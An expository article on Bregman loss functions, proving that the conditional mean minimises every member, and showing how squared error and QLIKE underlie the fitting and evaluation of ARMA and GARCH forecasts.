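# Bregman loss functions for fitting and judging forecasts, and their use in ARMA and GARCH models

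## Forecasts, losses and the ARMA and GARCH models

A Bregman loss function measures the error of a forecast. Each one comes from a strictly convex function, a function whose graph bends upwards everywhere. The best known is squared error, the square of the gap between the outcome and the forecast. Under every Bregman loss, the forecast with the smallest expected loss is the mean of the outcome, given what the forecaster knows at the time. Essentially no other losses have this property. Economists and statisticians use it when they fit two widely used time series models, ARMA models for the level of a series such as inflation and GARCH models for the changing variance of a series such as daily stock returns.

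Bregman losses take their name from work in convex optimisation. Brègman (1967), in *A relaxation method of finding a common point of convex sets*, sought a point that lies in several convex sets at once. The classical method projects a trial point onto each set in turn, and Bauschke and Borwein, in *Legendre Functions and the Method of Random Bregman Projections*, describe Bregman's step as extending it to projections based on a new notion of distance. The same formula arose separately in forecasting, where the statistician Leonard Savage wanted scoring rules that would elicit a person's probabilities and expectations as accurately as possible. Sono (2006) reports in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary, that Savage's paper grew out of at least ten years of discussion with the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti and appeared in December 1971, a month after Savage's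 death. The paper contains the theorem linking Bregman losses to the mean.

### Point forecasts and what the forecaster knows

A point forecast is a single number stated before the outcome is known. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that a forecast should be a whole probability distribution, but accepts that decisions, market rules and reporting requirements often call for one number. Reducing a distribution to one number means choosing which feature of it to report, and people who ask for forecasts do not always say which they want. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives two American surveys as examples. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, asks experts what they "expect" inflation to be, which a statistician will read as a request for the mean. The older Livingston survey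 asks only for "your forecast".

Write $y_t$ for the outcome in period $t$ and $f_t$ for the forecast of it. The information set, $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$, is everything the forecaster knows at the end of period $t-1$. In the models below it consists of the past values of the series itself, though in other settings it could include surveys, news or other series. The conditional mean is the average of the outcome given that information,

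$$\mu_t = E[y_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}],$$

and the conditional variance is the expected squared deviation from it, $E[(y_t-\mu_t)^2 \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}]$. Both can move from one period to the next, because the information does. For a daily stock return the conditional mean hardly moves at all, while the conditional variance can rise several times over after a turbulent week.

### Losses, and what it takes for one to be consistent

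A loss function $L(y, f)$ gives the penalty for forecasting $f$ when the outcome is $y$. The outcome is unknown when the forecast is made, so the forecaster aims for a small expected loss, $E[L(y_t, f)\mid\mathcal{F}_{t-1}]$, which is the average penalty over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the information $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ available at time $t-1$. Outside a simulation these probabilities are unknown, so forecasters estimate the expected loss by the average loss over a sample of forecasts and outcomes.

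Which forecast is better depends on the loss. If a quantity is 0, 1 or 8 with equal probability, its mean is 3 and its median is 1. The expected squared error is about 12.7 for a forecast of 3 and about 16.7 for a forecast of 1, so the mean is the better forecast. Under absolute error, $|y-f|$, the median is better, with an expected loss of about 2.7 compared with about 3.3 for the mean.

Neither result depends on the particular numbers. Expected squared error splits into two parts,

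$$E[(y-f)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(y) + (E[y]-f)^2,$$

and the forecaster controls only the second, which vanishes when $f$ equals the mean. For absolute error, imagine nudging the forecast up by a tiny amount. The error grows by that amount whenever the outcome lies below the forecast and shrinks by the same amount whenever it lies above. The nudge pays as long as more than half of the probability lies above, and so the best stopping place is the median.

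A loss is consistent for a target, such as the mean or the median, if no other forecast has a smaller expected loss than the target, whatever the distribution of the outcome. It is strictly consistent if only the target achieves the minimum. (This differs from the consistency of an estimator, which means that the estimator approaches the true value as the sample grows.) Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Gneiting points out, however, that squared error is strictly consistent for the mean only among distributions with a finite second moment. If the variance is infinite, every forecast has an infinite expected squared error, so the mean does no better than any other forecast.

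### Fitting a model and scoring its forecasts

A loss function does two jobs in forecasting, and much confusion comes from running them together. The first is estimation. A model has a vector of unknown parameters, $\theta$, and each value of $\theta$ turns the past of the series into a sequence of forecasts $f_t(\theta)$. To fit the model to $T$ past observations, one picks the value that makes the average loss on them smallest:

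$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L\big(y_t, f_t(\theta)\big).$$

Learning theorists call this empirical risk minimisation. Brownlees and Llorens-Terrazas (2021) study it in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Time Series* for the kind of forecasting rule that ARMA and GARCH models produce.

The second job is evaluation. Here the parameters stay fixed at $\hat\theta$, and the forecaster computes the average loss on $M$ later observations that played no part in the fit:

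$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+M} L\big(y_t, f_t(\hat\theta)\big).$$

The later data are necessary because $\hat\theta$ is chosen to give the lowest average loss on the first $T$ observations. Its average loss there tends to be lower than its loss on new data, and the gap tends to be larger for models with many parameters. Patton notes that even on new data, sampling variation alone can reverse the ranking of two forecasts when the evaluation sample is finite.

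A forecaster can fit a model with one loss and judge its forecasts with another. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) treats the strictly consistent losses for the mean as suitable for either ranking two sets of predictions or fitting a model by minimisation. But a mismatch between the fitting and judging losses can make a comparison unfair. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes studies that rank methods by mean absolute error after training only the new method on absolute error and all the others on squared error. This favours the new method because it was trained to predict the median, which minimises expected absolute error, while the others were trained to predict the mean.

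### The ARMA(1,1) model

ARMA stands for autoregressive moving average. In the simplest version with both ingredients, the ARMA(1,1), today's value depends on yesterday's value and on yesterday's shock:

$$y_t = c + \rho\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t + \eta\, \varepsilon_{t-1}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\rho$ is the autoregressive coefficient, $\eta$ is the moving-average coefficient, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a shock whose mean is zero given the past. The label (1,1) means that the model has one autoregressive lag and one moving-average lag.

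Today's shock has a conditional mean of zero, so the best guess of it is zero and the conditional mean of $y_t$ is

$$f_t = c + \rho\, y_{t-1} + \eta\, \varepsilon_{t-1}.$$

Nobody observes $\varepsilon_{t-1}$ directly. But it is the part of yesterday's value that yesterday's forecast missed, $\varepsilon_{t-1} = y_{t-1} - f_{t-1}$. Substituting this gives a formula with only observable things in it:

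$$f_t = c + (\rho+\eta)\, y_{t-1} - \eta\, f_{t-1}.$$

Suppose $c = 0.5$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $\eta = -0.3$, and yesterday's forecast was 2 but the actual value was 4. Today's forecast is then $0.5 + 0.5\times 4 + 0.3\times 2 = 3.1$.

The formula needs a starting value, and the first forecast is usually chosen by convention. A wrong starting value does little harm when $\eta$ lies between $-1$ and 1, because each step multiplies the resulting forecast error by $-\eta$, so it soon becomes small.

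### The GARCH(1,1) model

The level of stock returns is nearly unpredictable, but their size is quite predictable because large moves, up or down, tend to follow large moves. In 1982 Robert Engle proposed a model of this pattern and a test for it, which regresses today's squared return on past squared returns. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), the test finds the pattern in any daily equity series. Engle's model, ARCH (autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, the last word meaning changing variance), made today's variance depend on past squared shocks. In practice the model needed many past shocks, and so had many coefficients that were hard to estimate precisely. *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity* (Bollerslev, 1986) added past variance to the equation, so the model no longer needed so many past shocks.

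Let $r_t$ be a return whose conditional mean is zero. (If it is not zero, the analyst first fits a model for the mean, often just a constant, and works with what is left over.) The GARCH(1,1) model is

$$r_t = \sqrt{f_t}\; z_t, \qquad f_t = \omega + \alpha\, r_{t-1}^2 + \beta\, f_{t-1},$$

where the $z_t$ are independent draws with mean zero and variance one, $\omega$ is positive, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are not negative. The quantity $f_t$ is the conditional variance of $r_t$, and at the end of period $t-1$ the forecaster can already calculate it. When $\alpha+\beta$ is below one, the variance has a long-run average of $\omega/(1-\alpha-\beta)$.

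The zero mean has a consequence on which much of the rest depends. A variance is an expected squared deviation from the mean, and if the mean is zero the deviation is the return itself. So

$$f_t = E[r_t^2 \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}],$$

and forecasting the variance of the return is the same task as forecasting the mean of its square.

Squared returns include many small values and a few huge ones, so their median is far below their mean. Gneiting shows how misleading the wrong loss can be for such an outcome. He simulated 100,000 days of a GARCH(1,1) series with $\omega=0.05$, $\alpha=0.20$ and $\beta=0.75$, and compared three forecasters of its square, which has a long-run average of 1. The "statistician" knows the process and forecasts the true conditional variance, the "optimist" always forecasts 5, and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Under squared error, the statistician has the lowest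 average loss, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error, the pessimist does slightly better than the statistician, with an average loss of 0.96 compared with 0.97.

Absolute error is suitable for judging forecasts of the median, but its ranking should not be read as a ranking of variance forecasts. In this simulation the median of the outcome is $0.455 f_t$, and a fourth forecaster who forecasts this value each day lowers the absolute error to 0.86.

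### One recursion for both models

Ruppert, in *Statistics and Data Analysis for Financial Engineering*, remarks that GARCH models treat conditional variances much as ARMA models treat conditional expectations. For one-step forecasts the likeness is exact. Let $Y_t$ stand for the quantity whose mean the forecaster wants: the series itself in the ARMA case, the squared return in the GARCH case. Then both forecasts follow

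$$f_t = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_1 f_{t-1},$$

and only the meaning of the coefficients changes.

| Model | $Y_t$ | $\alpha_0$ | $\alpha_1$ | $\beta_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMA(1,1) | $y_t$ | $c$ | $\rho+\eta$ | $-\eta$ |
| GARCH(1,1) | $r_t^2$ | $\omega$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |

One can also see the connection by writing $v_t = r_t^2 - f_t$ for the error in forecasting the squared return. Putting $f_t = r_t^2 - v_t$ into the GARCH equation and rearranging gives

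$$r_t^2 = \omega + (\alpha+\beta)\, r_{t-1}^2 + v_t - \beta\, v_{t-1},$$

which is an ARMA(1,1) equation for the squared return, with $\rho = \alpha+\beta$ and $\eta = -\beta$. The shocks $v_t$ are unusual ones (their spread grows with the level of the variance) but their conditional mean is zero, as the model requires.

In use, the recursion updates the old forecast with the latest observation. With Gneiting's parameters, suppose yesterday's variance forecast was 1 and the return came in at 3, a large move. The new forecast is $0.05 + 0.20\times 9 + 0.75\times 1 = 2.6$. If the next return is zero, the forecast falls only to 2.0, because $\beta$ carries three quarters of the old value forward. Applying the recursion to itself over and over, for $\beta_1$ between $-1$ and 1, shows what it does with the more distant past:

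$$f_t = \frac{\alpha_0}{1-\beta_1} + \alpha_1\big(Y_{t-1} + \beta_1 Y_{t-2} + \beta_1^2 Y_{t-3} + \dots\big).$$

Every past observation enters, with a weight that shrinks geometrically. This is how Bollerslev's model replaces Engle's long list of coefficients with two.

Brownlees and Llorens-Terrazas derive the recursion differently. They choose $f_t$ to be as close as possible to a fixed constant, the last observation and the last forecast, with weights that add up to one. Under any Bregman loss, the solution is the weighted average of the three, which is the recursion. In Gneiting's example, the weights are 0.05 on the long-run variance, 0.20 on the last squared return and 0.75 on the last forecast. Brownlees and Llorens-Terrazas treat the recursion as a prediction algorithm and leave open how the data came about, so one can fit and score it even where neither an ARMA nor a GARCH equation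 is true.

With one recursion and one kind of target, a conditional mean, one might expect a single recipe for choosing the coefficients. The usual practice has two. People fit ARMA models by making the sum of squared errors small,

$$\sum_t (y_t - f_t)^2,$$

while for GARCH models they normally start from the likelihood of normally distributed returns, as *Modeling and forecasting of European Carbon Emission Allowance futures by ARIMA-TX-GARCH models* (2025) does for carbon prices. Without its constants and with the sign reversed, that amounts to minimising

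$$\sum_t \Big(\log f_t + \frac{r_t^2}{f_t}\Big).$$

The first sum contains only differences between outcome and forecast, while the second contains a logarithm and a ratio instead. If both models forecast the mean of $Y_t$, why do their losses look so different?

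## The Bregman family and why the mean minimises every member

The two sums look different because they come from different convex curves. Both losses are built from their curves in the same way, and this construction makes the mean the best forecast for any convex curve.

### The gap between a curve and its tangent

Each Bregman loss is generated by a strictly convex function $\varphi$. The loss for a forecast $f$ and an outcome $y$ is the vertical distance, measured at $y$, between the graph of $\varphi$ and its tangent at $f$. Because $\varphi$ is strictly convex, its graph lies above the tangent everywhere except at $f$, so the loss is zero when $y = f$ and positive otherwise.

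The graph has height $\varphi(y)$ at the outcome. The tangent has height $\varphi(f)$ at the forecast and slope $\varphi'(f)$, so at the outcome its height is $\varphi(f)+\varphi'(f)(y-f)$. The gap between them is

$$L(y,f) = \varphi(y) - \varphi(f) - \varphi'(f)(y-f).$$

It is zero when the forecast equals the outcome and positive otherwise.

Take $\varphi(u)=u^2$, whose slope at $f$ is $2f$. Then

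$$L(y,f) = y^2 - f^2 - 2f(y-f) = y^2 - 2fy + f^2 = (y-f)^2,$$

which is squared error. For a forecast of 2 and an outcome of 6, the parabola has height 36 at the outcome and the tangent has height 20. The gap is 16, or four squared.

Now take $\varphi(u)=-\log u$, which makes sense only for positive quantities such as a variance. Its slope at $f$ is $-1/f$, so

$$L(y,f) = -\log y + \log f + \frac{1}{f}(y-f) = \frac{y}{f} - \log\frac{y}{f} - 1.$$

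This is the loss that econometricians call QLIKE, short for quasi-likelihood. For the same forecast and outcome it equals $3-\log 3-1$, or about 0.90.

With the squared return as $y$, QLIKE is $r_t^2/f_t + \log f_t - \log r_t^2 - 1$. The last two terms do not contain the forecast, so they do not affect which coefficients minimise the loss. The first two terms are the expression that people minimise when they fit a GARCH model.

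Adding a straight line to $\varphi$ doesn't change the loss, because the graph and its tangent change by equal amounts. Doubling $\varphi$ doubles every loss but doesn't change how forecasts rank. The ranking therefore depends only on the relative curvature of $\varphi$ at different points.

### The proof

Let $Y$ be the uncertain outcome, $\mu$ its mean, and $f$ any forecast. First take the expected value of the loss. The numbers $\varphi(f)$ and $\varphi'(f)$ are constants, and the average of $Y-f$ is $\mu-f$, so

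$$E\,L(Y,f) = E\,\varphi(Y) - \varphi(f) - \varphi'(f)(\mu-f).$$

Next, do the same for a forecaster who reports the mean. With $f=\mu$ the last term vanishes:

$$E\,L(Y,\mu) = E\,\varphi(Y) - \varphi(\mu).$$

Subtract the second line from the first. The term $E\,\varphi(Y)$ cancels, and

$$E\,L(Y,f) - E\,L(Y,\mu) = \varphi(\mu) - \varphi(f) - \varphi'(f)(\mu-f) = L(\mu,f).$$

The right-hand side is the Bregman loss with the mean in place of the outcome. It is the gap at $\mu$ between the curve and its tangent at $f$, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when $f=\mu$. Any forecast other than the mean therefore has a larger expected loss. The argument uses nothing about the shape of $\varphi$ except its strict convexity.

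The mean minimises the expected loss for every member because only one term of the formula, $\varphi'(f)\,y$, contains both the outcome and the forecast, and that term is linear in the outcome. Its expected value is $\varphi'(f)\,E[Y]$, so the median, spread and skewness of $Y$ do not affect where the minimum lies.

The proof needs $E\,Y$ and $E\,\varphi(Y)$ to be finite. Squared error therefore needs a finite second moment, while QLIKE needs only finite means of $Y$ and $\log Y$. In a time series, the expectations are conditional on $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$. The forecast $f_t$ and the conditional mean $\mu_t$ are both fixed numbers given $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$, so the same proof shows that the conditional mean is the best forecast in every period.

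Suppose, for example, that $Y$ is 1 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2, so its mean is 2 and its median is 1. The table gives the expected loss of three forecasts.

| Forecast | Squared error | QLIKE | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the median) | 5 | 0.642 | 1 |
| 2 (the mean) | 4 | 0.335 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.407 | 2.2 |

Expected squared error and expected QLIKE are both smallest when the forecast is 2, although the outcome can never equal 2. Expected absolute error, which is not a Bregman loss, is smallest when the forecast is 1.

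### How an asymmetric loss can have the mean as its target

Under squared error, forecasts of 1 and 3 are equally bad in this example. Under QLIKE the low forecast is much worse. Its loss is 0.307 higher than that of the mean, while the high forecast's is only 0.072 higher. Measuring misses as ratios instead of units explains only part of this difference. A forecast of 4, twice the mean, has a loss 0.193 higher than that of the mean, which is still a smaller penalty than for forecasting half the mean.

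QLIKE penalises underprediction more heavily than overprediction, but the best forecast under it is still 2. Some other asymmetric losses would raise the best forecast. For example, if each unit of underprediction were penalised nine times as heavily as each unit of overprediction, the best forecast here would be 6.

The answer is in the derivative. If the forecast rises slightly, the loss from a single outcome $y$ changes at the rate

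$$\frac{\partial L(y,f)}{\partial f} = \varphi''(f)\,(f-y).$$

The factor $\varphi''(f)$ is the curvature weight, which is 2 everywhere for squared error and $1/f^2$ for QLIKE. Each outcome pulls the forecast towards itself with a strength equal to its probability times its distance from the forecast, multiplied by this weight. Suppose the outcome is 6 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8. At a forecast of 2, before the weight is applied, the upward pull is $0.2\times 4=0.8$ and the downward pull is $0.8\times 1=0.8$. The curvature weight multiplies both pulls by the same number, so they still cancel. Under absolute error the pull does not depend on distance, so the downward pull is 0.8 and the upward pull is only 0.2.

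The curvature weight does matter for the cost of missing the balance point. Adding up the derivative on the way from the forecast to the mean gives

$$L(\mu,f) = \int_f^{\mu} \varphi''(t)\,(\mu-t)\,dt.$$

For QLIKE the weight is 1 at a forecast of 1, a quarter at 2 and a ninth at 3. Errors therefore count more as the forecast moves from 1 up to 2 than as it moves from 3 down to 2.

Squared error is the only member of the family without such a tilt. Gneiting credits Savage with proving that, up to a constant multiple, it is the only Bregman loss that depends only on the difference between the outcome and the forecast, and the only one that is unchanged when the two are swapped. The first result holds because the derivative with respect to the forecast, $\varphi''(f)(f-y)$, can depend on the difference alone only if the curvature weight $\varphi''(f)$ is constant, which makes $\varphi$ quadratic.

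Averaging the derivative over the outcomes gives $\varphi''(f)(f-\mu)$. This is negative below the mean and positive above it, so the expected loss falls until the forecast reaches the mean and rises after that. A search that varies the forecast itself therefore cannot get stuck at another local minimum. This holds even if the loss is not convex in the forecast. QLIKE, for example, is concave once the forecast exceeds twice the outcome. Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019) point out in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions* that multiples of squared error are the only Bregman losses on the whole real line that are convex in the forecast everywhere.

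### The converse

A Bregman loss makes the mean the best forecast. The converse also holds under the three conditions in Gneiting's version of Savage's theorem: the loss is never negative and is zero for a perfect forecast, it changes continuously with the forecast, and its derivative with respect to the forecast exists and is continuous wherever forecast and outcome differ. If a loss that meets these conditions is consistent for the mean under every distribution with a bounded range, it has the Bregman form for some convex $\varphi$.

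None of the three conditions is demanding. If a loss gives a positive penalty to a perfect forecast, one can subtract that penalty, $L(y,y)$, without changing which forecast minimises the expected loss. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* also treats the link between the mean and the Bregman form as an equivalence under mild conditions.

Others reached the result from outside forecasting. Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities*, wanted to know which losses would train a neural network to output probabilities. They looked at outcomes between 0 and 1 and found that one ingredient fixes everything that matters, namely the penalty $h(f)$ for forecasting $f$ when the outcome turns out to be zero. The rest follows:

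$$L(y,f) = h(f) - y\int \frac{h'(f)}{f}\,df + C(y),$$

where $h$ has to be increasing and $C(y)$ is any term without the forecast in it. Starting from $h(f)=f^2$, one gets squared error. Starting from $h(f)=\log f$, one gets $\log f + y/f$, the GARCH expression. Twelve years later Banerjee, Guo and Wang (2005), in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor*, proved that under mild conditions the Bregman losses are the only ones for which the mean attains the smallest expected loss for every random variable.

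Gneiting sketches the reason, and names the method Osband's principle after a fundamental but unpublished work of 1985. It uses only outcomes that can take two values. Pick a forecast $f$, a value $a$ below it and a value $b$ above it. Let $Y$ equal $a$ with probability $p$ and $b$ otherwise, and choose $p$ so that the mean is exactly $f$:

$$p\,(f-a) + (1-p)(f-b) = 0.$$

If the mean is the best forecast, the expected loss is flat at $f$. Writing $L_f$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the forecast, this means

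$$p\,L_f(a,f) + (1-p)\,L_f(b,f) = 0.$$

The two equations together give

$$\frac{L_f(a,f)}{f-a} = \frac{L_f(b,f)}{f-b}.$$

If $a$ varies while $b$ stays fixed, the right-hand side does not change, so neither does the left-hand side. The same holds if $b$ varies while $a$ stays fixed. The ratio is therefore the same for all outcomes and depends only on the forecast. We write it as $h(f)$, unrelated to the earlier function $h$, which gives $L_f(y,f)=h(f)(f-y)$. If $h$ were negative, the expected loss would fall as the forecast moved away from the mean. So $h$ is non-negative, and there is a convex $\varphi$ with $\varphi''=h$. Integrating $L_f$ over the forecast from $f=y$, where the loss is zero, gives the Bregman formula.

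The proof can exclude absolute error because it requires the mean to be the best forecast under *every* distribution, including lopsided ones like the example, where 1 is four times as likely as 6. If a forecaster only meets symmetric distributions, as in an ARMA model with normally distributed shocks, the mean and the median coincide, so absolute error also has its minimum at the mean, without being a Bregman loss. The set of distributions must still be restricted in some way. Miller and colleagues note that if an unbounded outcome can have any distribution at all, no loss can guarantee the expected value as its minimum.

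### Which argument holds the forecast

In the formula for $L(y,f)$, the tangent touches the curve at the forecast. This is easy to get wrong because authors order the two arguments differently. Gneiting puts the forecast first, while Pfau's *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) puts the outcome first. In either order, the argument inside $\varphi'$ is the point where the tangent touches.

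For squared error a slip does no harm, since $(y-f)^2$ and $(f-y)^2$ are equal. For any other generator, drawing the tangent at the outcome gives a different loss with a different target. The expected value of $L(c,Y)$ as a function of $c$ is

$$\varphi(c) - c\,E\,\varphi'(Y) + \text{terms without } c,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives the condition that Pfau proves,

$$\varphi'(c) = E\,\varphi'(Y).$$

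The best $c$ is the point where the slope of the curve equals the average slope over the outcomes. *Generalising maximum mean discrepancy* (2026) calls this kind of average a quasi-arithmetic mean, which is found by transforming the values, averaging them, and transforming the result back. With $\varphi(u)=-\log u$ the slope is $-1/u$, so $1/c = E[1/Y]$ and $c$ is the harmonic mean. In the example $E[1/Y]=0.8+0.2/6\approx 0.833$, so $c=1.2$. With the generator $u\log u$ the slope is a logarithm plus a constant, so $c$ is the geometric mean, about 1.43.

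A programmer who types $f/y-\log(f/y)-1$ in place of QLIKE will therefore get a forecast of 1.2 where the mean is 2. The error is worse with stock returns because, if they are normally distributed, values of $r^2$ close to zero occur often enough that the average of $1/r^2$ grows without limit as the sample gets longer. The harmonic mean of the squared returns then shrinks towards zero, and so does the fitted variance.

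### Noise, bias and variance

The last line of the proof, rearranged, divides the expected loss of any forecast into two parts:

$$E\,L(Y,f) = \underbrace{E\,L(Y,\mu)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{L(\mu,f)}_{\text{distance from the mean}}.$$

The noise is the expected loss of the best possible forecast. For squared error, as before, it is the variance, which is 4 in the example, and a forecast of 1 or 3 adds 1. For QLIKE it is $\log\mu - E\log Y$, about 0.335, and forecasts of 1 and 3 add 0.307 and 0.072 respectively.

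The noise is unavoidable only for a forecaster with the given information. Someone who knew in advance which of the two outcomes was coming would forecast it exactly and have no loss. Forecasters who share the same information face the same noise, so it cancels when they are compared. Their losses then differ only because their forecasts lie at different distances from the conditional mean, as measured by the chosen loss. If the conditional mean is 2, squared error treats forecasts of 1 and 3 as equally far from it, but QLIKE does not. The two losses can therefore rank imperfect forecasts differently, even though both are minimised by the conditional mean.

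The split also applies when a model is too simple to reproduce the conditional mean. Miller and colleagues show that minimising the expected Bregman loss against the outcomes gives the same model as minimising it against the conditional means, so the scatter of the outcomes around those means does not affect the fit. Their example has six data points, with two outcomes at each of three input values. Fitting a straight line to the six points with a Bregman loss gives the same line as fitting it to the averages of the three pairs. With a fourth-power loss, $(y-f)^4$, the two lines would generally differ.

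A fitted forecast has one more source of error. It depends on the sample used to estimate the model, and another sample would have given a different number. Write $\hat f$ for this varying forecast and suppose that the outcome to be predicted is independent of the estimation sample. Pfau gives the further division

$$E\,L(\mu,\hat f) = \underbrace{L(\mu,\bar f)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{E\,L(\bar f,\hat f)}_{\text{variance}},$$

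where $\bar f$ is a central forecast, the number that minimises $E\,L(c,\hat f)$ over $c$. Here the averaging really is over the second argument, so $\bar f$ is one of the other averages: the ordinary mean of the forecasts for squared error, their harmonic mean for QLIKE.

An estimator that is unbiased in the usual sense can be biased under QLIKE. Suppose the mean of the outcome is 2, as before, and that half of all samples lead to a forecast of 1 and the other half to a forecast of 3. The average forecast is 2, so under squared error the bias is zero, and the variance is 1. Under QLIKE the central forecast is 1.5, the bias is about 0.046 and the variance about 0.144. These add up to about 0.189, the average of the two forecasts' excess losses, 0.307 and 0.072.

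Machine learning researchers have long wanted a decomposition like this for other losses, especially absolute error and zero-one loss (a penalty of 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one). In the decompositions they proposed, either the terms did not sum to the expected loss or the "variance" depended on the outcome. Heskes (2025) explains why in *Bias-variance decompositions*. Heskes calls a decomposition clean if noise, bias and variance sum exactly to the expected loss, the noise does not depend on the forecasts, the variance does not depend on the outcomes, and the bias depends on forecasts and outcomes only through their central values. Among continuous losses that are zero for a perfect forecast and positive otherwise, only Bregman losses and those that become Bregman losses after an invertible change of variable have a clean decomposition.

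Absolute error cannot be split into a bias and a variance that is the same for every outcome. Suppose again that the forecasts 1 and 3 are equally likely. Their average absolute error is 1 whether the outcome is 1, 2 or 3. If the variance is also the same for all three outcomes, the bias must be too. But the bias is the distance from the outcome to some central forecast, and no number is equally far from 1, 2 and 3.

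Heskes's class allows a change of variable, which makes it a little wider than the family of losses for which the mean is the best forecast. It includes $(\log y-\log f)^2$, which is squared error after taking logs of both arguments. This loss has a clean decomposition, but its best forecast in the example is the geometric mean, 1.43. A clean decomposition therefore does not show that the mean is a loss's best forecast.

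Heskes also notes that the convexity of these losses makes them sensitive to outliers, and that the more robust alternatives have no clean decomposition. The sensitivity is not much of a drawback when forecasting the mean, which is itself sensitive to outliers. If the rarer outcome in the example were 60 instead of 6, the mean would jump from 2 to 12.8 while the median stayed at 1. A loss that did not respond to this change would no longer be minimised by the mean. Someone who wants protection against extreme outcomes is better off choosing a different target.

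### Can one tell a forecaster's loss from the forecasts?

Economists sometimes try to infer a forecaster's loss function from published forecasts, for instance to learn whether the officials behind a budget forecast mind a shortfall in revenue more than a surplus. The proof limits what they can learn. A forecaster who minimises expected squared error and one who minimises expected QLIKE both report the conditional mean, so their forecasts are identical even though the second minds low forecasts much more than the first. Lieli and colleagues show that this changes if forecasters may only report values that the outcome can take.

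Go back to the outcome that is either 1 or 6, and let $q$ be the probability of 6. Without restrictions, both forecasters report the mean, $1+5q$. Now allow only the answers 1 and 6. Under squared error the two possible mistakes cost 25 each, so the forecaster answers 6 when $q$ is above one half. Under QLIKE, answering 1 when 6 happens costs about 3.21, and answering 6 when 1 happens costs only about 0.96. The switch comes at

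$$q = \frac{0.96}{0.96+3.21} \approx 0.23.$$

With $q=0.2$ both forecasters answer 1. With $q=0.3$ the first still answers 1 but the second answers 6, so an observer can tell them apart.

Lieli and colleagues work through the same effect for an outcome that is 0 or 1, using a family of Bregman losses built from exponential functions, and find a different switching point for each member. They then prove that any two Bregman losses that are not multiples of each other will lead to different forecasts in some cases, given enough variation in the probabilities and in the permitted answers. They suggest a stock analyst's buy, hold or sell recommendation as a real example, which can be read as a forecast of whether the share will beat, match or trail the market, with nothing allowed in between.

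The same device fails for losses whose target is the median. Absolute error and $|\log y-\log f|$ both lead to the median, and a median can always be one of the values that the outcome takes, so the restriction changes nothing. However, *On the Recoverability of Forecasters' Preferences* (Lieli and Stinchcombe, 2012) shows that, among all continuous losses, essentially different ones rarely give the same forecasts in every situation.

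This is difficult in practice because it requires the probabilities the forecaster had in mind. Lieli and colleagues assume that the researcher knows them, which they describe as a best case. A survey that collects only point forecasts does not supply them.

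## Checking whether a loss belongs to the family

The derivative of a Bregman loss with respect to the forecast is $\varphi''(f)(f-y)$. Conversely, any loss whose derivative is a positive function of the forecast times $(f-y)$ is a Bregman loss, up to an added term that does not depend on the forecast. Differentiating an unfamiliar loss is therefore enough to check whether it belongs to the family.

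### Two derivative tests

A loss belongs to the Bregman family if its derivative with respect to $f$, divided by $y-f$, contains no $y$ and is negative for every permitted forecast. The quotient is then $-\varphi''(f)$. If the quotient still contains $y$, the loss does not belong to the family.

For QLIKE the calculation is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = -\frac{y}{f^2}+\frac{1}{f} = -\frac{y-f}{f^2}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{1}{y-f}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = -\frac{1}{f^2}.$$

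The outcome has dropped out and the sign is negative, so QLIKE passes. The test also gives the generator, because integrating $\varphi''(u)=1/u^2$ twice yields $-\log u$ plus a straight line that does not affect the loss.

The second, quicker test is whether the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outcome $y$ is independent of the forecast $f$. In a Bregman loss, $y$ and $f$ appear together only in the term $\varphi'(f)\,y$. This term is linear in $y$, so differentiating twice removes it and leaves $\varphi''(y)$, which is $1/y^2$ for QLIKE. Patton (2004), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, credits the condition to Hansen and Lunde, who used it for ranking variance forecasts.

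The quick check is reliable only for a loss that is smallest when the forecast equals the outcome. The loss $(y-2f)^2$ passes it, because its second derivative in $y$ is 2, which does not contain $f$. But the best forecast under this loss is half the mean, so it is not in the family. The first test rules it out, because $-4(y-2f)/(y-f)$ still depends on $y$.

The table shows the results of both tests for QLIKE and for three losses that fail. Linex (linear-exponential) is $e^{a(y-f)}-a(y-f)-1$. With $a=1$, its penalty grows exponentially when the forecast is too low and roughly linearly when it is too high. The last column gives the best forecast under each loss for the earlier example, where the outcome is 1 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2, so the mean is 2.

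| Loss | $\partial L/\partial f$ divided by $y-f$ | $\partial^2 L/\partial y^2$ | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLIKE | $-1/f^2$ | $1/y^2$ | 2 |
| $(\log y-\log f)^2$ | $-2\log(y/f)\,/\,[f(y-f)]$ | $2[1-\log(y/f)]/y^2$ | 1.43 |
| $(y/f-1)^2$ | $-2y/f^3$ | $2/f^2$ | 4 |
| Linex, $a=1$ | $-(e^{y-f}-1)/(y-f)$ | $e^{y-f}$ | 4.42 |

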